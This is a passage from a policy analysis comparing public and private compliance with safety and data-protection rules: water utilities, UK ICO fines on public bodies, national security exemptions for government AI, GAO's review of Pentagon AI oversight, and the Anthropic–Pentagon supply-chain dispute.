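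Much of the disagreement seems to come from the size of the systems studied. Fu and his co-authors included tiny systems, such as a motel with its own well, while Konisky and Teodoro looked only at utilities serving at least 10,000 people. In Fu's estimates for large systems that supply communities, public ones have about 0.18 more monitoring violations a year than private ones, almost exactly Konisky and Teodoro's figure. But when Fu's team compared systems of all types within the same municipality, the monitoring gap between large public and private ones nearly disappeared, so the match isn't robust.

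Fu and colleagues also suggest that some private utilities skip tests on purpose, because a missed test costs the owner little, while a test that finds contamination may force the owner to buy new equipment. They found many private systems that never submitted the missing samples. If some utilities do skip tests on purpose, private utilities have more health violations than the records show, which partly explains why their record looks better. A company could similarly avoid finding bias in a hiring model by not testing for it.

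An older study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro dispute this conclusion and argue that, after allowing for differences in method, the study's results broadly match their own findings.

The systems in all these studies were public or private for other reasons, so differences between the places could explain the results. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing municipal systems in four US states, before and after their sale to private companies, with similar systems that stayed public. Privatisation led to about 1.4 fewer violations and a 20% fall in an index of regulated contaminants. The fall in contaminants matters because filing paperwork on time could not have caused it.

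Her working paper also casts doubt on the idea that companies comply because they fear fines. A drinking water violation brings no immediate fine; the state usually starts with a reminder letter or phone call, and the typical violation in her data took about a year to fix. The private utilities she studied may charge prices that give them a return on their investment, so they have more reason to buy new equipment than a town council worried about water bills. Private systems also tended to charge more. If investment explains the improvement, a public agency might comply better with a larger testing budget than with a larger fine.

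The water evidence has two weaknesses. GAO found that the EPA's database contains errors about who owns each utility, and that the EPA does not check those entries. Random errors would make public and private utilities look more alike, so the true gap could be larger. Also, Water Finance & Management's *New data suggests regulated water companies deliver higher quality water* describes an analysis that favoured private utilities and was paid for by their trade association.

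On balance, this evidence suggests that public bodies comply somewhat less well than similar companies when both face the same rule. That is a good reason not to assume they comply better, but the gap is too small, and drinking water too different from software, to predict how much worse a ministry would run an AI system than a bank would.

### How AI companies keep their promises and obey the law

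AI companies have a poor record of their own. In 2023, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

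Those scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would score zero. Brookings also measured disclosure when it found that most entries for high-impact federal AI lacked some required information. Both sectors publish less about their safeguards than they promised or the rules require, but these figures can't show which sector has better safeguards.

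New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the longest-running binding AI laws for employers. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to publish a bias audit and notify the applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. US agencies also decide for themselves whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision.

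The city found few violations because it did little to look for them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. Private firms, like federal agencies, can neglect a rule for years if nobody checks whether they follow it.

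For the newest laws, there are disputes about compliance but no compliance rates. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards required by its own safety framework. OpenAI denied this and said the framework required those safeguards only in narrower circumstances. SB 53 requires developers to follow the plans they publish, so California can enforce those commitments. The public has no similar right to enforce OMB's AI memorandum.

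### Why breach counts can't settle it

Data breach counts alone don't show whether public bodies or companies are more likely to lose data. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* counted 12,195 confirmed breaches worldwide, 946 of them (8%) in public administration. The report relies on cases that police forces, security firms and others choose to share, and US agencies must report incidents that a private company could often keep quiet. Comparing risk would also require knowing how many organisations each sector has and how much data they hold.

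Britain comes closer to a common measure, because public bodies and companies must report serious breaches to the same regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Public bodies sent an average of 404 reports a month between early 2021 and mid-2024, according to the ICO's figures. Health bodies sent the most, but hospitals hold far more sensitive data than most firms. The ICO warns that a report doesn't necessarily mean anyone broke the law, since an organisation can take every reasonable precaution and still suffer an attack.

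### Why a fine on government may go round in a circle

Even if public bodies comply less well, fining them might not help. Suppose a regulator fines a department £5 million out of its £100 million budget. The money goes to the Treasury, which also funds the department. If the Treasury makes up the loss, both end up where they started. If it refuses, the department must manage on £95 million, and the government has £5 million to spend on something else. A company fined £5 million loses the money for good, and its owners bear much of the cost.

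Opponents of fining public bodies often object both that the money returns to the government and that the public loses services. Either objection can be true, but not of the same money. If the Treasury refunds the fine, services aren't cut. If it doesn't, the fine hurts the department and gives its managers a reason to avoid another one.

Whether a fine affects public services depends on the body. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions told the ICO that a fine would not have directly affected its front-line services, because the law obliges it to pay everyone who qualifies for a benefit. Officials in the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland said that fines do affect their services. Their fines go to the Treasury in London, and they don't get the money back.

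### How much regulators can fine each sector

Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each EU member state decide whether, and how heavily, its regulator can fine public bodies. Article 99(8) of the AI Act does the same for fines under that Act. For the EU's own institutions, Regulation 2018/1725 on data protection and Article 100 of the AI Act set separate limits on fines, which are much lower than those for companies.

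| Breach | Maximum for a company | Maximum for a national public body | Maximum for an EU institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious data protection breach | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Each country decides | €50,000 per breach, up to €500,000 a year |
| Banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Each country decides | €1.5 million |
| Breach of most other AI Act duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Each country decides | €750,000 |

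For most companies the limit is whichever amount is higher, so a large developer could pay billions for a practice that would cost the European Commission at most €1.5 million. Under Article 100, fines on institutions go to the EU's general budget, which funds those institutions, and no fine may stop an institution from working effectively. The AI Act is still stricter in one respect than the data protection rules, because it lets the EDPS fine an institution for the breach itself, while those rules allow a fine only for disobeying an order.

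The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) found that 37% of data protection regulators in GDPR countries impose no fines on public authorities, 33% impose reduced ones and 27% treat them like companies. Portugal's regulator fined the national statistics institute €4.3 million over the 2021 census, partly because it had not told people that questions about religion and health were voluntary. The review compared the rules but not how well public bodies complied under each, so it can't show whether countries without fines have more breaches.

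### Britain's trial of smaller fines

Britain is the best-documented case because its regulator changed its policy on fines while the law stayed the same. Parliament had chosen to allow fines on public authorities. In June 2022 the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, announced a two-year trial in which he would fine them only in the most serious cases and rely more on reprimands, which are published criticisms without a penalty. In a letter published by his office (ICO, 2022), he argued that large fines come out of service budgets rather than from shareholders, so people affected by a breach "get punished twice".

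The ICO issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, up from 39 in the previous two years. Its review estimates that fines would have totalled £23.2 million without the policy, instead of £1.2 million. The table gives some of the larger cases.

| Public body | What went wrong | Proposed fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | A company used a database of learners' records for commercial purposes | £10.03 million | Reprimand |
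| Police Service of Northern Ireland | A spreadsheet exposed its whole workforce | £5.6 million | £750,000 fine |
| Hackney council | Attackers encrypted 440,000 files | £1.35 million | Reprimand |
| Tavistock and Portman NHS trust | A group email revealed sensitive information | £784,800 | £78,400 fine |
| Ministry of Defence | An email exposed the addresses of Afghans eligible for relocation | £700,000 | £350,000 fine |

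The £1.2 million includes the Northern Ireland police fine, which the ICO issued in October 2024, after the trial had ended. During the trial, the ICO collected less than £480,000 in three fines. The £23.2 million is also uncertain, because organisations can argue a proposed fine down. Companies do this too. The ICO first proposed to fine the outsourcing firm Capita £45 million over a 2023 cyberattack but settled for £14 million.

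#### What the review found

The review's evidence on whether the policy worked is mixed. Complaints about public bodies fell by 3% in the trial's first year and then rose by 20%, while their breach reports rose by 5% and then 19%. The ICO had not expected to see the policy's effect in these figures within two years, since many of the cases began before the trial. It relied mainly on what the public bodies' own data protection officers told it.

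Nearly half of the 22 central government officers who answered its survey said their department had improved its procedures because of the policy. After reading a reprimand to the Department for Work and Pensions, some departments tightened how they removed personal details from documents. Officers in councils, police forces and the health service were more negative. Several said it was harder to get money and attention from senior managers without the threat of a fine. One had avoided publicising the policy because staff who thought they could be fined were more careful.

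This contrast is more informative than the averages because central departments received both smaller fines and much more contact with the regulator, including meetings between Edwards and their chief operating officers, while the rest of the public sector mostly received only the smaller fines. The pattern suggests that the extra contact helped and that reducing fines alone may have done harm. However, the review had no control group, and the ICO was assessing its own policy by asking people whose employers would have paid the fines.

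Edwards acknowledged in the ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) that opinion was divided. He kept the policy, and the ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025) set out factors that can still lead to a fine for a public body, including a threat to life, a high degree of negligence, repeated breaches, and discrimination or bias from automated decisions. A council whose AI wrongly singled out one ethnic group for fraud checks could therefore be fined, possibly without a discount.

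The policy covers public authorities but not the companies that work for them. If a department and its contractor both mishandled claimants' data while running the same AI system, only the department could ask for leniency on this ground. The regulator also chose to offer the discount, and a successor could reverse that choice without Parliament's approval.

#### The Northern Ireland police

In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that contained hidden data. The data included the surname, initials, rank and role of all 9,483 officers and staff, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Dissident republicans still target police officers in Northern Ireland, and many officers hide their job even from relatives. In complaints quoted in the ICO's penalty notice, one officer described leaving the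 police, and others described sleepless nights and paying for cameras at home.

The ICO called the PSNI negligent because a suitable safeguard would have been simple and cheap. Two months earlier, a national police unit had warned every force about hidden data in spreadsheets. The PSNI had forwarded the warning to the relevant staff without further instructions.

The ICO cut the PSNI's fine by 87%, from £5.6 million to £750,000, because of the force's finances. It was still the largest fine on a public body since the policy began, according to DAC Beachcroft's *PR and penalties*. The PSNI's deputy chief constable called even the reduced fine regrettable, since the force was already struggling to pay for the changes the regulator wanted. The ICO fined the social media company Reddit more than £14 million for failing to protect children's data, according to IAPP's *ICO's Edwards reflects on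 tenure as commissioner amid rapid change*.

The case complicates the arguments both for and against fines, because neither earlier fines nor publicity prevented the error. Between 2013 and 2018 the ICO fined two London councils and a hospital trust between £70,000 and £185,000 for similar spreadsheet errors, and it published the details of each case.

### Publicity, budgets and compensation

Defenders of the British policy reply that public bodies care more about their reputation than about money. The ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) adds that the regulator can raise a problem with senior officials or Parliament, which is less effective with a private firm. As evidence of progress, the paper reports that almost half of Scottish councils answered at least 90% of people's requests for their own data on time. More than half therefore fell short, even though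 the right to see your own data is one of the oldest in data protection law.

American drinking water regulation offers better evidence that publicity improves compliance. A 1996 law required utilities to report their violations to customers every year. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) found that this significantly reduced health violations for at least four years. Most large US water utilities are publicly owned, so the result probably applies to government as well as to companies. But households that receive a report about their own tap water have an obvious reason to complain. Far fewer people read a reprimand on a regulator's website, and the ICO found that few officials outside central government knew about its reprimands.

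Fines can also work through budgets. A manager who has to explain a £5 million loss to a minister may lose a promotion, even if the government as a whole loses nothing. The council officers who had used the threat of fines to win money for data protection describe the same mechanism. The ICO acknowledges in its review that few studies have measured how sanctions affect public bodies, and that most of those are American.

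Compensation avoids much of the circularity problem because the money goes to the people harmed. More than 6,000 people have brought claims against the Northern Ireland police over the spreadsheet, and Echo Live's *PSNI fined more than €900,000 for ‘egregious’ data breach* reported that the force had accepted liability. At an average of only £1,000 each, those claims would cost £6 million, eight times the fine. Compensation still comes from public funds and could still reduce policing, but a fine could leave victims with less policing and no payment.

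The claim that penalties don't work on public bodies is therefore partly right about fines, especially when the treasury that collects the money also replaces it. That is a reason for regulators to choose a different sanction, such as an order to stop using a system, but not for lawmakers to remove the duty itself. If a police force had no duty to protect its staff's data, a regulator couldn't reprimand it for a breach and staff couldn't bring a claim.

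## National security and defence

The case for exempting government AI from safety obligations is strongest in national security. Soldiers sometimes can't wait a month for a safety test, as a benefits office usually can, and their enemies would want to see the results. Both the EU AI Act and OMB's memorandum M-25-21 exempt AI used for national security. Governments defend the exemption with four claims: publication would help enemies, they have to keep up with rivals, other law already governs force and spying, and, in the EU, national security is the responsibility of the member states.

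### Secrecy

Some AI safety obligations work by informing the public, which can also help an enemy. If an army had to describe the training data of a target-recognition model in a public register, an enemy could learn that the data included few images of vehicles in snow, and attack in winter. Even the existence of an entry can reveal sensitive information. If an intelligence service had to register translation software for one rare dialect, the entry would show whom it was listening to.

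These are good reasons not to publish, but most safety obligations don't require publication. An army can test its model in snow, record how often it fails and warn the soldiers who use it, all on a classified network. A spy would still want to steal a list of the model's faults, and every extra inspector might leak it. Edward Snowden, who copied a large number of US intelligence files in 2013, was a contractor with a security clearance. This danger justifies limiting who can read such records, but armies can still keep them. They already keep records of faults in their aircraft and missiles, because crews would die without them.

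Secrecy also makes internal checks more important. Reporters found the gaps in civilian agencies' AI safeguards by reading public inventories, and claimants can sometimes tell when a benefits system has made a mistake. Outsiders cannot check a secret system in either way, so internal tests may be the only protection against its faults.

Defence ministries can publish some information about how they manage AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes an AI ethics advisory panel, with members from universities, industry and civil society, that has met ten times. Each part of the ministry has also named a senior officer for responsible AI. This information is of almost no use to an enemy, but the public can't learn from it whether any particular system is safe.

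### Speed

In its January strategy, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), describes the military's adoption of AI as a race. If an opponent's drones can choose targets in seconds, an army that takes six months to approve defences against them may lose people in the meantime.

AI companies also say they are in a race, but legislators have not accepted this as a reason to skip safety tests. War is different because delay can kill, but so can errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Testing can also save time later. GAO notes that the Defense Department, in its 2022 policy, expected responsible AI to speed up adoption because people are quicker to use systems they trust.

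In some emergencies, an untested defence will still be better than none. An urgent procedure like the one the EU AI Act gives police and rescue services could let an army test a system while using it. Urgency is a much weaker argument for exempting software that schedules truck repairs, or a weapon that takes years to buy.

### Laws on war and intelligence

Existing law applies to military AI. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and take precautions to spare civilians. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check that new weapons are lawful. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also requires autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo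 realistic testing. Intelligence services have their own rules, such as a 1978 US law that requires court approval for much foreign intelligence surveillance inside the country.

Defenders of the exemption have a fair point that a general AI law written with banks and hospitals in mind would suit missiles poorly. But these older laws cover weapons and surveillance much better than ordinary software errors. For example, a model might mistranslate an intercepted phone call and lead an analyst to put an innocent person on a watchlist. No one has attacked a civilian, and the interception may have been lawful, but better testing of the model could have prevented the harm. Directive 3000.09 is also an internal standard, so the department can rewrite it.

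Lawmakers could address concerns about duplication by exempting a system only if another binding rule gives equivalent protection. Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 includes this condition in its exclusion.

### The European Union and its member states

The EU's treaties leave national security solely to each member state. This is a strong argument for national rather than EU regulation of intelligence services, but it doesn't follow that those services should have no duties. Even if the EU can't require testing, the French or German parliament can.

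The EU's Court of Justice has also refused to let governments avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. Its leading case, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), concerned French rules that made telecoms companies keep data on everyone's communications and use algorithms to search it for signs of terrorism. The Court held that EU law applied because the rules imposed duties on private companies, but that it does not cover measures a state carries out entirely by itself. On the same day, the Court applied this reasoning to British rules that made telecoms companies hand over data in bulk to intelligence agencies.

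The judgment also set conditions for the algorithms. A state can use them only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision to use them. The models must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must re-examine each match before the state acts against anyone. These conditions resemble the AI Act's duties on accuracy and human oversight. France made this kind of surveillance permanent in 2021, which suggests that its intelligence services could work within the conditions.

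*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) reports that member states responded to the judgment by seeking wider exclusions in new laws. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with the Court's case law because it also covers companies. A challenge on that ground might fail, because the Court was interpreting an existing privacy law, and the EU's lawmakers can choose not to regulate something in a new one. Vogiatzoglou also points out that data protection law still applies if an intelligence service's system uses data that internet providers or the police collected. The people whose data is used therefore keep some protection, but the system doesn't have to undergo the testing and documentation that the AI Act otherwise requires.

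#### How far the label stretches

The Court's case law limits how far a government can relabel police work to avoid the AI Act. Under *La Quadrature du Net*, national security covers threats, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. The Court treats the general and permanent risk of serious crime or disturbances as a matter of public security instead. In 2022 it applied this distinction to an Irish murder case that relied on phone data, and held that even particularly serious crime isn't a national security threat. A government would therefore struggle to justify treating a drug investigation as a national security matter.

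Terrorism is harder to classify because both police and intelligence services deal with it. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Court's test depends on how severe and immediate a threat is, which a developer can't know when it sells the software. Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission and national authorities have to apply the exclusion, and their record is discouraging. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus phone spyware scandal, in which governments invoked national security to avoid EU oversight.

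#### A defence system that police later use

Suppose a company builds software for an army to track people across drone footage. Because the software is used exclusively for military purposes, the company has no obligations under the AI Act and keeps no technical file. Three years later, the police borrow the software to search for a robbery suspect. The exemption no longer applies, so the police have to make sure the software complies with the Act.

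Police who take over an army's AI system may find it very difficult to document how it was built and tested. The training footage could be classified, the engineers may have left, and some tests may never have been run. The police would then have to test the software from scratch or do without it. An army that expects to share a system therefore has a practical reason to document it from the start, even though the law doesn't require this.

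Vogiatzoglou expects the "exclusively" test to limit the exclusion in practice, because many suppliers sell to both military and civilian customers and might not profit from a separate version that ignores the AI Act. This is plausible for general products such as translation software, but less convincing for weapons and surveillance systems, particularly now that European governments are spending much more on defence and can pay for products made only for them.

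### National security systems in the United States

M-25-21 takes its definition of a national security system from FISMA. The first part of the definition covers systems, including contractors', that involve intelligence, military command, weapons, or code-breaking and secure communications for national security. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, but not routine administrative ones such as payroll.

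A second part of the definition covers any system that an agency protects at all times under the rules for classified information, so AI can be exempt because of the network it runs on. M-25-21 presumes that using a model to rank job applicants on an ordinary network is high-impact, but the safeguards no longer apply if the agency moves the model to a fully classified system, even though an unfair ranking does the applicant the same harm.

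The Defense Department's other AI isn't exempt from M-25-21's safeguards, but the department doesn't have to list it in an AI inventory. GAO therefore left the department out of a comparison of agencies' inventories. If the department used a high-impact model in a hospital for soldiers' families, outsiders would have no inventory entry to help them check its safeguards.

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI and a framework of rules for AI in national security systems. The framework prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. High-impact uses required testing, risk assessments, trained operators and human oversight. Agencies had to keep a yearly inventory of these uses, though not a public one. Chief AI officers could grant waivers. The rules were close to the civilian ones of the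 same year, so the White House evidently thought intelligence and military agencies could follow most of the civilian rules.

It is unclear whether the framework is still in force. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum, he ordered a review of the actions taken under it. His order did not mention the memorandum, so it neither confirmed nor cancelled the framework. Since the inventories are not public, outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies still follow it. The Defense Department's own policies are a better guide to what the largest of those agencies now requires.

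### GAO's review of the Defense Department

The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and calls its method of applying them Responsible AI. In 2022 it divided the work into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", such as developing tools and processes for each stage of an AI system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the work, and the military services and defence agencies carry out much of it.

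GAO published a review of the programme on 14 October 2026. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses across the department as of February 2026, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reported that they thought the true number was probably higher. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) that the department had set four years earlier were still unfinished.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI use each. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes gives these results:

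| Question | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Has the organisation set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 had |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 had |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Do any requirements for the system match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

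The respondents were better at setting up committees than at writing requirements for particular systems. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system they were asked about, a basic gap for software that might identify targets. But GAO warned that ten uses are too few to represent the whole department. A system can also have safety requirements that are worded differently from the department's. The survey ended in August 2025, so it can't measure the effects of the strategy that followed in January 2026.

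Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article from a site that covers AI disputes. The tools help staff test a system and document the case that it is safe, according to Johnson's (2025) slides on the department's AI assurance work. The Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about their models' data and algorithms. Neither problem justifies weaker duties, because the department could adapt the tools for classified networks and ask for more information when it buys a model.

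The programme was also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with.

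GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the office's staffing. The department agreed to both, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations. One was to set a timetable for identifying the department's AI workforce, and GAO had received no update on it by September 2025. GAO considered another earlier recommendation met because the department's 2023 AI strategy adopted principles from GAO's accountability framework.

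GAO examined all this and published its findings without endangering any operation. Its review is therefore some evidence that outside scrutiny of military AI is possible despite the need for secrecy.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Until then, Responsible AI had mainly meant making systems safe and trustworthy. According to GAO, the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without supplier usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.

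Defense One (2026) quoted another part of the new definition, which rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Accuracy is a proper safety concern, since a commander needs to know how many tanks are on a hill. But a model can answer truthfully and still fail under jamming, and removing every supplier restriction doesn't make a model more reliable. The definition now focuses more on what a supplier might forbid than on whether the system works.

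The strategy left the ethical principles in place, and in October GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the department applies them. But the strategy directed the CDAO to bring AI guidance into line with the new instructions. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

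A board like this could be useful, because old software rules can delay a good tool for months. But it can also waive testing rules that the department wrote for itself, so those rules guarantee little. Legislators who want a safeguard to survive pressure for speed need to put it in a statute, which the board can't waive.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The new contract terms led to a dispute over whether a supplier can limit what the military does with its AI. The Defense Department had used Claude, Anthropic's model, on national security work under a special usage policy since March 2025. The policy allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept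 those two.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect the military from sabotaged or compromised products. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

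#### The two sides

The department holds that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour in later versions. He also said that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad raised concerns that the company might stop its software from working. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the administration, argued in court that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

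Anthropic says Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about a person and use AI to combine them into a detailed account of that person's life. Anthropic denied having objected to particular military operations, and Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

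The argument about democratic control is serious. Voters can't remove Amodei, and it would be constitutionally strange for a country's army to need a company's permission to act. But a standard of "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and the department interprets much of that law and writes some of the rules itself. The supplier may also know more than the department about how a model fails.

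#### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, which led to two cases. The district court in California ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| Issue | District court, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
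|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, and its motives did not matter |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, and any error in giving notice was harmless |

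The two laws define supply chain risk differently, so both courts' conclusions on it can stand. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree more directly about free speech. The California judge relied on the government's public attacks on Anthropic and on its contradictory behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger.

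The courts also gave different weight to the fact that Anthropic can't access a version of Claude or switch it off once the department has installed it on its systems. The California court treated this as fatal to the government's original case. The D.C. Circuit replied that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

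On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

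#### Who sets the limits

Even the California ruling does not give a supplier the right to decide how the military uses its product, and it leaves the department free to choose any AI supplier. The courts disagreed about whether the government could also exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

A supplier's terms are also a weak safeguard, even while they are in force. Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude, so the department could have broken them without Anthropic knowing. If the department switches to a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses", the limits no longer apply.

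Congress could settle the matter by deciding which uses are unlawful and what testing an autonomous weapon needs. That would answer the department's objection to a private veto, because elected legislators would set the limits. It would also answer Anthropic's concern about outdated surveillance law. Until then, the executive branch largely decides for itself, subject to existing law and any supplier terms it accepts.

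The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also discourage suppliers from putting safety warnings into their contracts. A company can still tell the Pentagon that its model misidentifies people at night, but if it insists on a term that forbids using it for that purpose at night, it now risks losing far more than that contract.

### Duties that can survive secrecy

Lawmakers could decide separately whether each safety obligation should apply to national security AI, instead of exempting it from all of them. Few obligations depend on publishing information, and most of those that do have a confidential equivalent.

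| Duty | Can a secret programme meet it? | Possible version |
|---|---|---|
| Public registration | Often not | A full list for cleared inspectors, and a total for the public |
| Telling people that AI affected them | Often not at the time | Notice once the danger has passed, or a cleared lawyer who acts for them |
| Testing before use | Yes | Tests on classified networks, with a short procedure for emergencies |
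| Logging | Yes | Records with the same classification as the data |
| Reporting serious failures | Yes, in private | Classified reports to legislators |
| Independent review | Yes | Inspectors or judges with clearances |
| Stopping an unsafe system | Usually | An order to stop, with a recorded exception if stopping would cost lives |

Some secret national security work is already subject to checks. The Defense Department's information security is evaluated every year, even though the results are classified. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications needed independent authorisation from the start. The Court accepted that such surveillance could be secret.

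The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges hear the government's surveillance applications in secret, shows that cleared reviewers can correct a secret programme but need accurate information about it. In 2011 the court found that the National Security Agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. It ruled that part of the programme was unconstitutional, and the agency changed its procedures. But the collection had gone on for years before the government described it accurately, and the judge noted that this was the third substantial misrepresentation of a major programme in less than three years. Cleared inspectors of military AI would therefore need to run their own tests and read the logs themselves, because an agency's description of its own system may be wrong. They would also need protection from dismissal by the officials they inspect.

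## The argument for equal or stronger obligations on government

Most government AI isn't secret. The main reason to regulate it strictly is the power a government has to act on its output. A bank and a benefits agency might use the same software to look for fraud. If the software wrongly flags someone, the bank can close their account, while the agency can stop their income, demand repayment of years of benefits and take the money from their wages.

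The argument for equal or stronger duties has five premises.

1. The state can compel people, for example by taking their money or their liberty.
2. People can't take their business elsewhere.
3. A government decision usually stands until the person affected overturns it.
4. The state holds data that no company can demand.
5. One error can repeat across a whole population.

Some companies share some of these features. A credit-scoring firm can repeat an error across millions of people, and a household with only one electricity supplier can't switch. Some technology companies know more about people than their governments do, although a company can't punish anyone for refusing to declare their income. The clearest difference is in the third premise, because a company that thinks you owe it money generally has to persuade a court before it can take your wages, while an agency can often take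 the money first and leave you to appeal.

### From equal duties to stronger ones

Lawmakers make companies test their AI because its faults can harm people. If the same fault does at least as much harm when a government agency uses the AI, and the agency's other obligations would not prevent that harm, the agency should have to test too. Courts and elections seldom make up for a missing testing requirement, because few people learn that AI was involved in a decision about them.

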